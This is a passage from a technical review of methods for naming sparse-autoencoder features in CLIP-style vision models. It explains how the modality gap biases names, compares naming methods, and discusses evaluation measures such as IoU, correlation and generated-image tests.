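The first term is the same for every image and word. The second is a word bias, as strong as that of a decoder direction with α = ‖μ_I‖. The third depends only on the image, and the last measures how well the particular image and word match. How much the unwanted terms matter depends on how one matches a column with the activations. Oikarinen and Weng tested four ways of doing this.

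Cosine similarity is the measure most affected by the words' average dot products with the images. Suppose a feature is active with strength 1 on 1% of the images, and two words both have an average dot product of 0.15 with the images. The first word's dot products have a standard deviation of 0.03 and a correlation of 0.5 with the feature's activations. The second word's have a standard deviation of 0.04 and a correlation of 0.4. Their cosine similarities with the activations are 0.196 and 0.199, so the second word scores higher. If we subtract each word's average dot product first, the similarities become 0.50 and 0.40, and the first word scores higher.

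**Rank reorder** sorts the images by their values in a word's column, rearranges the activations into that order, and measures how much they change. Adding the same number to every value in a column doesn't change the order, so neither the constant nor the word bias has any effect. The image term can still change the order, but centring the words removes it.

**WPMI** (weighted pointwise mutual information) scores a word by how probable it is for the images that activate the unit most. A softmax over the words turns each row into probabilities, which cancels the constant and the image term but leaves the word bias. With the published settings (28 images and a multiplier of 2), a word whose bias is 0.02 higher gains 28 × 2 × 0.02 = 1.12 on every unit. The method then subtracts 0.6 times the logarithm of the word's average probability over all units, which reduces this advantage to about 0.45.

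SoftWPMI subtracts the whole logarithm, which would cancel almost all of the word bias if every image were either fully in the set or fully out of it. But it gives each of the top 100 images a probability between 0.97 and 0.998 of belonging to the set, and the remaining 0.002 to 0.03 sets a floor on the image's contribution. With 20,000 words, most word probabilities are far below this floor, so the word bias multiplies a word's score instead of adding to it. At the published multiplier of 10, raising the bias by 0.02 makes the score about 1.2 times as large.

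Oikarinen and Weng compared the four on the output units of a ResNet-50 classifier, where the correct name for each unit is its ImageNet category. The vocabulary was the 1,000 category names.

| Matching rule | Unwanted terms that remain | Accuracy with ImageNet images | Accuracy with CIFAR-100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | All three | 15.9% | 8.5% |
| Rank reorder | Image term | 89.8% | 36.3% |
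| WPMI | Part of the word bias | 87.0% | 23.8% |
| SoftWPMI | Part of the word bias | 95.0% | 46.2% |

They suspect that cosine similarity does badly because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the unit, but the constant offset could also be the reason. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the three better rules also concentrate on the most strongly activating images.

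Output units are easier to name than most SAE features because each has one correct name, which is on the list. Oikarinen and Weng judged the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen neurons a good match in 65.5% of cases.

The method can name things that the images don't show. With CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds, it gave the correct breed to 46 of 118 dog units and the correct species to 22 of 59 bird units. This probably works only because the units have graded values for every image. An SAE feature for herons may be zero on all images without herons, which would leave the method with nothing to match.

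### Passing the words through the encoder

*Sparse CLIP* trains a new CLIP model whose embedding coordinates are themselves sparse features. It changes ordinary training in two ways, widening the final projection from 768 to 55,296 dimensions and adding a ReLU. It uses no decoder or reconstruction loss. In smaller trials, widening improved accuracy only when combined with the ReLU. An L1 penalty or TopK made the embeddings sparse from the start of training and led to lower accuracy.

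The researchers also found that a lower cap on the multiplier 1/τ makes the embeddings sparser. They trained their sparser model with a cap of 40 on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, and about 0.5% of its features are active at a time. It reached 77.0% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary model trained for comparison. The gap was larger in retrieval, where the sparser model ranked the right image first for 41.8% of MSCOCO captions, compared with 45.5% for the ordinary model.

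Each feature is named after the words that activate it most, out of 98,619 given to the text encoder. These words combine the first word of each synonym set in the dictionary WordNet with 20,000 common English words. Images are therefore compared with texts only during training. Because no activation is negative, a feature can add to the similarity between an image and a caption only if both activate it, which encourages the model to use the same features for both. After only 1% of the training, most features already responded to both images and texts.

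A feature that responds to both words and images may not respond to the same thing in each. The researchers compared each feature's top words with its top images from a sample of 80,000. They report high correlations for most features, but support this with examples rather than a score. Some examples match clearly, such as "dog", "cat" and "David Beckham", while others match less well. One feature responds to British currency, buildings and food, but its top words are mostly names of cities. Another has "conjunctivitis" as its top word but also responds to pictures of eye make-up.

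An experiment that edited features gives better evidence of agreement. The researchers connected the image encoder to a language model and asked it to name the main subject of each of 50,000 ImageNet images. When they switched off the features that the text of the correct label activates most, the answers moved away from that label. The features they had selected with text therefore carried the matching visual content.

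Passing words through an ordinary image-trained SAE is less promising. If e_i is row i of the encoder matrix, feature i's score for a word is

e_i·(t − b_pre) + b_enc,i

Both biases contribute the same amount for every word, so the ranking depends only on e_i·t. This is the same as naming by direction, but with the encoder direction instead of the decoder's, and any component of e_i along the image centroid produces a word bias. The offset can also push every word's score below zero, which leaves the feature without a name. With TopK, a word must also score higher on this feature than on most others. In a split dictionary, the text features may take all k places, in which case the word "dog" would never activate the image feature for dogs.

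### Showing the images to a language model

A multimodal language model can name a feature by describing what the images that activate it have in common. Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, did this for an SAE with 32,768 features, trained on the second-to-last layer of CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder. They first discarded features whose activation never exceeded 0.5 and those active on so many images that their average activation exceeded 0.1, which left 3,103. For each remaining feature, they gave GPT-4o the five most strongly activating images, with the regions that didn't activate the feature blacked out, and asked for the shared concept in two or three words.

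All 3,103 names cost about $7, or 0.2 cents each. At that price, naming the full dictionary would cost about $74, a small expense compared with the work of checking the names.

The accuracy of the names is less clear. Choi and Lim checked their stability by giving the same images and prompt to a second model, LLaVA-NeXT. The average cosine between the two models' descriptions was 0.75 with CLIP's text encoder and 0.86 with a text encoder from OpenAI. These values look high, but even unrelated MSCOCO captions have an average cosine of 0.51 in CLIP. The published examples make the scale easier to read:

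| GPT-4o | LLaVA-NeXT | Cosine, OpenAI | Cosine, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| knitted fringe | textured | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| convertible cars | vehicles | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| red rooster | rooster | 0.93 | 0.81 |

The two models' descriptions of a typical feature are thus about as similar as "vehicles" and "convertible cars". They agree on the general subject but not necessarily on how specific the feature is. Both descriptions are also based on the same five images, so both could miss what the feature responds to in other images.

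The gap in CLIP cannot affect these names, because CLIP's text encoder is not used to produce them. The multimodal model has to relate images to language in its own way, and its errors may follow different patterns.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) have a language model name features from image captions. They divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have LLaVA 1.5 describe the texture, shapes and colours in each square. Gemma, a text model, then reads the captions of five strongly activating images alongside the feature's activation in each square, and infers the concept. Naming one feature takes 80 captions, but models with 4 to 12 billion parameters inferred concepts about as well as one with 26 billion. The method also works for image encoders that have no text encoder, such as DINOv2, whose feature directions cannot be compared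 with words.

To score a description, Chiaburu and colleagues had Gemma use it to predict the activations on other images. The correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged between 0.02 and 0.43, depending on the SAE, image encoder and dataset. A low correlation does not necessarily mean the name is wrong, since the problem could be in the captions, the prediction or the feature itself. They also note that most terms in the descriptions were rather generic, which could be a result of what the captions leave out.

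### Training directions to lie near words

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, give features their names during training. They work with language models, whose internal vectors often have the same number of dimensions as the embeddings of the input tokens (words or parts of words). To the reconstruction error of a TopK SAE they add a term that rewards each decoder direction for being close to some token:

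L = L_recon − λ · average over i of max_v cos(d_i, w_v)

Here w_v is the fixed embedding of token v. The nearest token can change during training, and the one nearest at the end becomes the feature's name. There is no modality gap because the activations and the tokens belong to the same language model.

In GPT-2-small, between 89% and 94% of the directions in the first 11 of 12 layers ended up with a cosine of at least 0.8 with their token. For an ordinary SAE, the cosines were about 0.1 to 0.2. Random vectors would give about 0.15, so the nearest token provides very little information about a feature of an ordinary SAE in this model. The extra term did not make reconstruction worse, as both SAEs explained 96.5% of the variance. Fixing the directions to be exactly the token embeddings made reconstruction worse than always predicting the mean.

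A different kind of gap can still arise between a model's layers and its input. In Llama-3.1-8B, with λ 50 times as large, 92.8% of the directions passed the same threshold in the first layer, but few did in the last layer. Zhang and colleagues expect the method to work better where the activations are closer to the input embeddings.

They also warn that a token name does not explain the feature. As with Byrman and colleagues' extra training, the high cosine is not independent evidence of meaning. In a more informative example, a sentence about a café on Baker Street, the features that stood out most from the sentence average had names such as "located", "Street" and "corner".

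Applying the same loss to CLIP images would bring the modality gap back. Every word embedding contains a large component along the text centroid, so the loss would pull all directions towards that centroid. Sums of these directions would fit image embeddings poorly, as with uncentred words in SpLiCE. A bias could absorb part of the difference, but centring both the images and the words before training would be safer.

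*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reuses SAE feature labels that came from text. A multimodal language model projects image tokens into its own space, and the method applies the labeled SAE to them there. The labels are only useful if the projected image tokens resemble text closely enough.

### A direction can match a word but not the sound

The most direct evidence against selecting features by direction comes from music retrieval. In *Steering Dense Music Retrieval with Open-Vocabulary Concept Discovery*, Guinot, Riou and colleagues (2026) wanted to let listeners ask for similar music with, say, more piano or no guitar. They used two models that place music and text in a shared space, CLAP and MuQ, and trained SAEs with 4,096 features on the models' audio embeddings of 10-second clips. To change the amount of piano, they needed to know which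 features represent piano.

They first tried Discover-then-Name's comparison in reverse, searching for the best features for each word instead of the best word for each feature. For about 300 tags, they computed the cosine between the tag's text embedding and every decoder direction, and kept the features more than four standard deviations above the mean. If the cosines were normally distributed, only about 0.13 features out of 4,096 would be expected to pass that threshold, but many tags had several. A concept can therefore be spread over a group of features, none of which represents all of it.

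Their alternative, which they call inversion, selects the group jointly. It looks for a sparse code s whose reconstruction x̂(s) points in nearly the same direction as the text embedding t and also resembles real audio:

minimise 1 − cos(t, x̂(s)) + γ Γ(x̂(s))

Γ is the Mahalanobis distance from the distribution of 10,000 audio embeddings, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where real audio varies little. The weight γ is 0.0001. The search takes about 20 milliseconds per concept on an ordinary processor and does not require paired audio and text.

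As in SpLiCE's regression, joint selection can keep near-duplicates from filling the group.

To compare the methods, Guinot and colleagues selected the same number of features with each method for each of the 20 most frequent tags in a music collection. They counted how many of these features were active on clips with the tag, and trained a small classifier to detect the tag from these features alone. They scored the classifier by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random clip with the tag above a random clip without it.

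| Measure | Selection by cosine | Inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group active on clips with the tag | Baseline | 10% to 70% better |
| AUROC of the classifier | About 50%, which is chance | About 65% to 80% |

The features with the best text match thus gave the classifier almost no information about whether the clip had the tag. This supports the study's main argument that a feature's direction can lie close to a word even when matching audio does not activate the feature.

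The way both methods weight features may exaggerate the difference. To reduce the influence of generic features, they multiply each feature's score by log(N/n), where N is the number of clips and n is the number that activate the feature. With 10,000 clips, a feature active on one clip with a cosine of 0.1 scores 0.92, while a feature active on 1,000 clips with a cosine of 0.3 scores 0.69. The weighting can therefore favour features that very few clips activate. This may affect inversion less, because its penalty keeps the reconstruction close to real audio, and one of its two versions starts the search from the features of a real clip.

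The study also lacks a comparison with centred text embeddings. Centring matters for this task because the offset d·μ_T differs between features. Inversion doesn't remove the offset, since its target still contains the text centroid, but the penalty discourages reconstructions that look more like text than audio.

Guinot and colleagues then used the selected features to edit searches. For the same amount of unwanted change, inversion changed the intended concept more than cosine similarity did, and edits based on cosine similarity often moved the search towards the text embeddings. They compared only the top tenth of results at each level of unwanted change, so the comparison shows what each method can achieve with good settings rather than what a user would typically get.

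The result is a reason for caution about naming features by direction, more than a measurement of how well it works. The offset that may have misled the search for features cancels out when comparing words for a single feature. But a feature named "violin" from its direction may still be inactive on violins, and the direction alone would not show this.

### Direction or activation?

| Method | Cost | Images needed for naming | Possible names | Where the gap can enter |
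|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming by direction | One matrix product | None | Words on the list | Comparison of directions with words |
| CLIP-Dissect | About 4 minutes for five layers of a ResNet-50 | A varied set without labels | Words on the list | Comparison of images with words, though the better rules cancel most of it |
| Sparse CLIP | One pass per word, after training a new model | None | Words on the list | Training of the shared features |
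| Multimodal language model | About 0.2 cents per feature | Those that activate the feature most | Any short phrase | Not through CLIP's text encoder |

Speed and cost are no longer strong reasons to prefer naming features by direction. Comparing 8,192 features with 20,000 words takes about 170 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor does in under a second. But a method that takes a few minutes or costs a few dollars is also practical for most research projects.

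A better reason to name features by direction is that it requires no images. Someone who has only the weights of an SAE trained on private medical scans can still name its features this way, while CLIP-Dissect and multimodal language models need suitable scans. However, the methods that use images reveal dead features, because no images activate those features and a language model has nothing to describe.

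A language model can also describe a feature that no single word fits. It could label the feature named "bros" earlier as "pairs of animals or people". But names from a fixed list are easier to search and count, because two features with the same meaning can get exactly the same name. A language model might instead call one "vehicles" and the other "convertible cars".

Naming a feature from the images that activate it reduces or avoids the gap, but the name depends on which images one looks at. Including images with medium and weak activations would show more of what the feature responds to. Masks like those of Choi and Lim would help when the images that activate the feature most strongly happen to share an unrelated background.

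## How can one tell whether a name is right?

One can check a feature's name against labelled images, generated images, predicted activations or people's judgement. These checks measure different things, and several popular ones barely distinguish the right name from one that is too broad or too narrow. Checks that use CLIP can also repeat the error that produced the name.

### Three questions about one feature

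Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give an example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The feature is active on the dogs and the cat only. Three questions about it have separate answers:

- Does the feature respond to one thing? It does, because all the pictures that activate it show pets.
- Does the name describe that thing? "Animal" does, but "flamingo" does not.
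- Does the name separate it from similar things? "Pet" does, but "animal" also applies to the bear, the monkey and the flamingo.

With the name "flamingo", the feature passes the first question and fails the other two. With "animal", it fails only the third.

Answering the first question doesn't require a name. Oikarinen and colleagues describe a method in which Zimmermann and colleagues show people a group of strongly activating images and ask whether a new image is similar.

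The other two questions require labels. Let A be the number of images that activate the feature, C the number to which the name applies, and B the number that meet both conditions. Then

recall = B / A

precision = B / C

IoU = B / (A + C − B)

IoU (intersection over union) is another name for the Jaccard index.

| Name | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
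| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the same for "pet" and "animal", and precision is the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Only IoU singles out "pet".

These definitions treat the name as a prediction of when the feature is active. Other studies treat the feature as a detector of the named thing, which swaps precision and recall, so one has to check which convention a study uses.

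Two further measures don't require a cut-off between active and inactive images. If a_i is the feature's activation on image i and c_i is 1 when the name applies and 0 otherwise, their correlation is

r = (1/n) Σ_i (a_i − ā)(c_i − c̄) / (σ_a σ_c)

where ā and c̄ are the means and σ_a and σ_c the standard deviations. AUC (the AUROC of the music experiment) is the chance that a positive image outscores a negative one, with ties counting half. In the version that Oikarinen and colleagues call inverse AUC, the positives are the images to which the name applies, and the activations are the scores. In their ordinary AUC, the positives are the images that activate the feature, and the labels are the scores. That version does need a cut-off for activity.

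### Which measures fail simple checks?

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures in two ways. Both tests start with the correct labels for a neuron. The missing labels test deletes half of them at random, which imitates a name that is too specific. The extra labels test adds random images until the labelled set has doubled, which imitates a name that is too general.

A useful measure should fall in both cases. The researchers counted how often each measure fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, for real neurons in vision and language models and for ideal neurons that match a concept perfectly. A measure passed if it did so more than 90% of the time in every version of the tests.

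Only five measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Cosine similarity here compares a list of activations with a list of labels, not two vectors in CLIP's space.

The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, on neurons with a known function, such as the output neurons of a classifier. The column shows how well each measure ranked correct names above wrong ones. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores about 0.

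| Measure | Falls with missing labels | Falls with extra labels | Ranking of known names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| F1 or IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Inverse AUC | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
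| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Correlation, top and random images | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

The first two columns are for real neurons. The row for top and random images uses the same correlation formula, but half of its images are among those that activate the neuron most. This choice of images is enough to make the measure fail when it would otherwise pass.

Most failures occur because few images activate the neuron. Suppose that a feature is active on one image in 1,000 and has a perfect name. Doubling the labelled set by adding inactive images lowers AUC only from 1 to 0.9995, because the added images are a tiny share of all the inactive ones, but IoU falls to 0.5 and the correlation to 0.71. SAE features are often this rare, so the choice of measure matters more for them than for ordinary neurons.

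Oikarinen and colleagues got almost the same results with real broader categories as with random additions, which may seem unlike real naming errors. They consider passing necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity passes, for example, although it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

Human ratings, like recall, can fail to show that a name is too broad. Raters usually see only the images that activate a feature most strongly and say whether the name fits, as in the user study by Rao and colleagues. They may approve "animal" for a pets feature because they never see that a bear doesn't activate it. In one evaluation of CLIP-Dissect, Oikarinen and Weng chose the features at random and used two raters, which prevents a favourable choice of examples but doesn't solve this problem. It would be better to show raters a mix of images that do and don't activate the feature, without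 revealing which is which, and ask whether the name fits each one. One could then calculate any of the measures above from their answers.

### Generating images from the name

Few datasets have labels for every word in a vocabulary of 20,000. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, avoid the need for labels by creating the images:

1. A text-to-image model generates images from the name, for example 50 pictures of a submarine.
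2. The network under study processes these images and a control set of ordinary photographs.
3. A score compares the activations on the two sets.

They use two scores. If b stands for the activation on a generated image and a for the activation on a control image, these are

AUC = share of all pairs (a, b) with a < b

MAD = (mean of b − mean of a) / standard deviation of a

Kopf and colleagues tested the method on output neurons of four ImageNet classifiers, where each neuron's correct name is known. Correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, and random names had 0.44 to 0.49. The average MAD was 6.5 to 13.1 for correct names and close to zero for random ones. The method can therefore detect a completely wrong name.

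Comparing a feature's activations on generated and control photographs is much worse at detecting a name that is too narrow. If 2% of the control photographs show pets and activate the pets feature as strongly as the generated ones, "dog" and "pet" both have an AUC of 0.98. The two scores are what Oikarinen and colleagues call inverse AUC and a form of the difference in mean activation, and both fail their missing labels test.

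They argue that this weakness is inherent in the approach. A control photograph of a dog counts as a negative example because nobody generated it from the word "dog". A measure that passed the test would give the right name a lower score because of these missing labels. One remedy is to estimate precision from the generated images and recall from ordinary ones, then combine them into F1. Another is to have a separate model judge whether the name applies to each image, including the control photographs.

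For SAEs, the AUC formula also needs to count ties as half, because it currently gives them no credit and a sparse feature is exactly zero on most images. Suppose a feature is zero on 99% of the control images and 40% of the generated ones, and the other generated images all activate it more strongly than any control image does. The formula gives 0.60, whereas counting ties as half gives 0.80. Without this change, a feature that is zero on all the generated images scores 0 instead of about 0.5, so a score of 0.5 no longer corresponds to chance.

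Kopf and colleagues compared three naming methods on neurons in the second-to-last layers of six models. The average AUC ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.73 to 0.96 for INVERT and 0.44 to 0.65 for MILAN. They point out that INVERT chooses its names by maximising AUC, so the test may favour it. MILAN often produces descriptions such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which are hard for a text-to-image model to draw, so its low scores may be partly due to the generator. The naming method in *LINE* (2026) overlaps more closely with its test, because it generates images of candidate concepts itself and its names are then scored with CoSy.

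### Predicting activations from the name

A name should also let someone predict how strongly the feature responds to a new image. To test this, a model or a person uses the name to predict the feature's activations on some images. The score measures how well the predictions correlate with the real activations.

*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tests explanations that GPT-4o wrote for neurons in the multimodal model LLaVA. GPT-4o could not locate objects precisely enough, so the researchers use Grounded SAM 2, a model that marks the part of an image that a phrase describes. They predict an activation of 1 inside the marked region and 0 elsewhere, then correlate these predictions with the neuron's activations across the image. An SAE trained on CLIP's final embeddings has only one activation per image, so the correlation would have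 to be across images instead of regions.

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) proposes using CLIP or a similar model to make predictions for whole images. It also proposes testing how much of the network's behaviour a name explains by replacing a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measuring how much the network's final output changes.

In their September 2026 study of vision SAEs, Chiaburu and colleagues use captions of image squares both to find names and to test them. For the test, they take five strongly activating images that were not used to find the name and five random ones. The language model is given the name and the captions of the 160 squares in these images, and predicts each square's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. The correlation between the predicted and true activations is the feature's autointerpretability score.

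Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions among the squares. The average score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on what the captions describe. The drop doesn't show that the names are specific enough, because half of the test images are among the most strongly activating ones. The same was true of the version of correlation that failed the extra labels test.

One of their examples shows how a doubtful name can score well. The language model described a feature as responding to green vegetation, and this name scored 0.76. But among the squares used to find the name, one with blue sky and white clouds had an activation of 6, the same as a leaf and higher than a patch of grass, which had 5. Two squares with a bird's feathers had 3. "Background behind a bird" might fit better, although there are too few squares to tell.

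### Do the measures agree with one another?

Chiaburu and colleagues also compared their score with six standard measures:

- R², the quality of the reconstruction
- the share of features that are active at a time, which they call sparsity
- the OOD (out-of-distribution) score, which is 1 minus the average cosine between a decoder direction and the embedding closest to it
- coherence, the highest cosine between any two decoder directions
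- connectivity, the share of feature pairs that are ever active on the same image
- the monosemanticity score, a measure of how similar the images that activate a feature are

They trained three types of SAE with 12,288 features on three image encoders (DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer, ViT) and three datasets (birds, 100 ImageNet categories and Caltech 101), for 27 combinations in total. For each SAE, they calculated the autointerpretability score from up to 200 features with the highest average activation. The table shows averages over the nine SAEs of each type.

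| SAE | Features active | R² | Coherence | Monosemanticity | Autointerpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla (ReLU and L1) | 50% | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

Of the 21 pairs of measures, only three had a correlation beyond ±0.6: sparsity with the OOD score, sparsity with coherence, and the OOD score with coherence. The last two correlations had the opposite sign to what the researchers expected. The monosemanticity and autointerpretability scores, both designed to measure interpretability directly, did not correlate with each other. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough to verify that SAE features are interpretable.

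This conclusion is reasonable, but part of the disagreement may come from how they calculate the monosemanticity score. Their formula for a feature is

MS = 1/(n(n−1)) Σ_i Σ_{l≠i} a_i a_l S_il

where a_i is the activation on image i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and S_il is the cosine between images i and l. The sum is divided by the number of image pairs, not by the total weight a_i a_l, so rare features get low scores. A feature with an activation of 1 on 1% of the images and 0 on the rest scores only about 0.0001, even if those images are identical. A feature with an activation of about 0.5 on nearly every image scores about 0.075 if the images have an average cosine of 0.3. This fits the results, in which the sparsest SAEs have the lowest monosemanticity. Dividing by the total weight would give the average similarity of the images that activate the feature.

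The SAEs are also unusual. In the Vanilla SAEs, about 6,000 features are active at a time to rebuild an embedding of 384 or 768 numbers. On all three datasets, their coherence is 0.3146 for DINOv2 and 0.2111 for both of the other encoders. Among 12,288 random directions, the highest cosine between any two would be about 0.29 in 384 dimensions and 0.21 in 768. Training on different data would be unlikely to produce identical values so close to chance. These decoder directions may have hardly moved from their random starting values. If so, their autointerpretability score of 0.26 would be more useful as a baseline than as a result for trained features.

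The correlations also compare averages for whole SAEs, not individual features. The measures rank these 27 SAEs differently, but two measures could still give similar rankings of how easy the features within one SAE are to understand.

The OOD score can even be misleading when features are named by direction. A low score is meant to be good because it means that decoder directions lie close to real embeddings. But all embeddings share the centroid, so a large mean component also brings a direction closer to them. An SAE could therefore improve its score through a larger mean component, which would make its names less reliable.

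### How well does the caption-based score match people's judgement?

Chiaburu and colleagues asked 21 people to do the same task as the language model, and kept the answers of the 16 whose descriptions were specific enough. The survey covered two features of a matching pursuit SAE trained on bird pictures. Participants saw five images with each square's activation, described what the feature responded to, and then predicted the activations in ten other images on a scale from 0 to 2. The task took 25 minutes on average.

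Most participants recognised the two concepts, which were branches and water. Predicting the activations was harder:

| Feature | Score of the language model | Average score of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 |

The researchers then calculated a score for each image and compared the model's scores with the participants'. The correlation was 0.62 over 14 images (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). They analysed the other six images separately because the feature was inactive in all their squares. The model correctly predicted this inactivity for four of the six, and seven participants did so for all or nearly all of them.

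This result modestly supports the caption-based score. The interval is wide, and each data point is an image, not a feature. The result suggests that the same images were difficult for the model and the participants, but two features are too few to show that features with a higher score make more sense to people. Both features also scored far above the average for their SAE type, so the survey provides little evidence about the obscure features for which a reliable score would be most useful.

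### What happens when CLIP judges its own names?

The survey did not test names chosen from a word list. The modality gap matters when the judge compares images with words in the same embedding space that was used to choose the name.

The dog feature from earlier, with direction 0.8m + 0.6a, was named "photo" because of its mean component. A common way to check such a name is to embed the feature's top images and measure their cosine with the word. If those dog pictures also have the embedding 0.8m + 0.6a, their cosines are the same as the feature's, 0.40 with "photo" and 0.36 with "dog", so the wrong name passes the check.

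Projecting m out of the direction corrects the name to "dog" but lowers the same judge's score from 0.40 to 0.36. A study that evaluated corrections this way could conclude that removing the word bias makes names worse.

The word bias can be corrected in the same way as for CLIP-Dissect's cosine rule, by subtracting each word's average cosine over all images before comparing words. If dogs are rare in the collection, the average is about 0.40 for "photo" and about 0 for "dog", so after subtraction "dog" scores 0.36 and "photo" scores 0. Correlating a word's cosines with the feature's activations has the same effect.

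A model that both names a feature and checks the name can also repeat its other errors. If CLIP associates canoes with lakes, it may name a lake feature "canoeing" and then score lake pictures as good matches for "canoeing". *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* warns that using the same model to explain a neuron and to predict its activations may overestimate the explanation's quality. The language model in the study by Chiaburu and colleagues did both jobs. *Linear Explanations* uses a different SigLIP model for the predictions, which is safer, but two models trained on similar captions can still make the same mistake.

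*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) uses CLIP to check whether a feature's label matches the feature's effect on generated images. The researchers steered an image generator with an SAE feature and found that adding the feature's label to the caption made the caption 5.8% more similar to the resulting images. This increase supports the label only if it is larger than the increase for images generated without steering, because adding a word can bring a caption closer to images in general.

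### A test that would isolate the effect of the gap

A limited search found no study that names the features of one SAE before and after correcting for the gap and checks both sets of names against independent labels. The closest is the blonde-hair experiment in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, but it compares two different SAEs. It does have an outside reference, because gender is a known spurious cue for hair colour in that dataset.

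A controlled test would keep the SAE, its activations and the vocabulary fixed and change only how the names are chosen:

| Version | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Original directions and words | The starting point |
| Centred words, not rescaled | A check of the code, since no name should change |
| Centred and rescaled words | The effect of differences in word length |
| Directions without the component along m | The effect of the mean component |
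| Directions with a random change of the same size | How many names change only because two words were nearly tied |
| The component along m plus a random remainder | Which names the word bias produces without any specific content |

The labels should come from people who looked at separate images, and the vocabulary should consist of the labelled attributes, so that every possible name has a score. The collection has to be large, because a feature active on one image in 1,000 would be active on only about 20 images out of 20,000.

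The main score would be the correlation between each feature's activations and the labels for its name. Neither depends on a text embedding, so the gap cannot bias the score. Two reference values help interpret it. Shuffling the names among the features gives the score expected from unrelated names, while keeping the number of features per word the same. Choosing the best word on the list for each feature with half of the labelled images, then scoring it on the other half, shows how much any correction could achieve.

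One should then split the results by the size of the mean component α. If the mean component is the cause, removing it should improve the names of features with a large α, hardly affect the rest, and reduce the number of features assigned to each hub word. An equal improvement for features with large and small α would point to another cause. Since features with a large α may also be active more often, one should compare groups with similar activation frequencies.

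A short list of attributes leaves out most of the words that could become hubs, so a second round should use the full vocabulary. People would need to judge only the features whose names changed. They would see both names in random order, with a mix of images that do and don't activate the feature, and decide which names apply to each image.

These invented figures show how the scoring works. Suppose a feature is active with equal strength on 20 of 1,000 labelled images. Its name is "outdoors" before the correction and "dog" afterwards. "Outdoors" applies to 500 of the images, including 18 of the 20 that activate the feature, and "dog" applies to 30, including 16 of the 20.

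| Measure | outdoors | dog |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 18/20 = 0.90 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| Precision | 18/500 = 0.04 | 16/30 = 0.53 |
| IoU | 18/502 = 0.04 | 16/34 = 0.47 |
| Correlation | 0.11 | 0.64 |

Someone who looked only at the images that activate the feature would prefer "outdoors". The correlation clearly favours "dog".

Now suppose that the SAE has 1,000 live features, 800 with a small α and 200 with a large one. These invented averages are again correlations:

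| Features | Original names | Without m | Random change | Shuffled names | Best word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small α (800) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Large α (200) | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| All | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.38 |

In this invented case, the correction raises the score by only about 0.02 over all features. Among the fifth of features with a large α, it raises the score by 0.12, more than half of the 0.21 difference between the original names and the best words on the list. The modality gap would be a serious problem for those features and nearly irrelevant for the rest.
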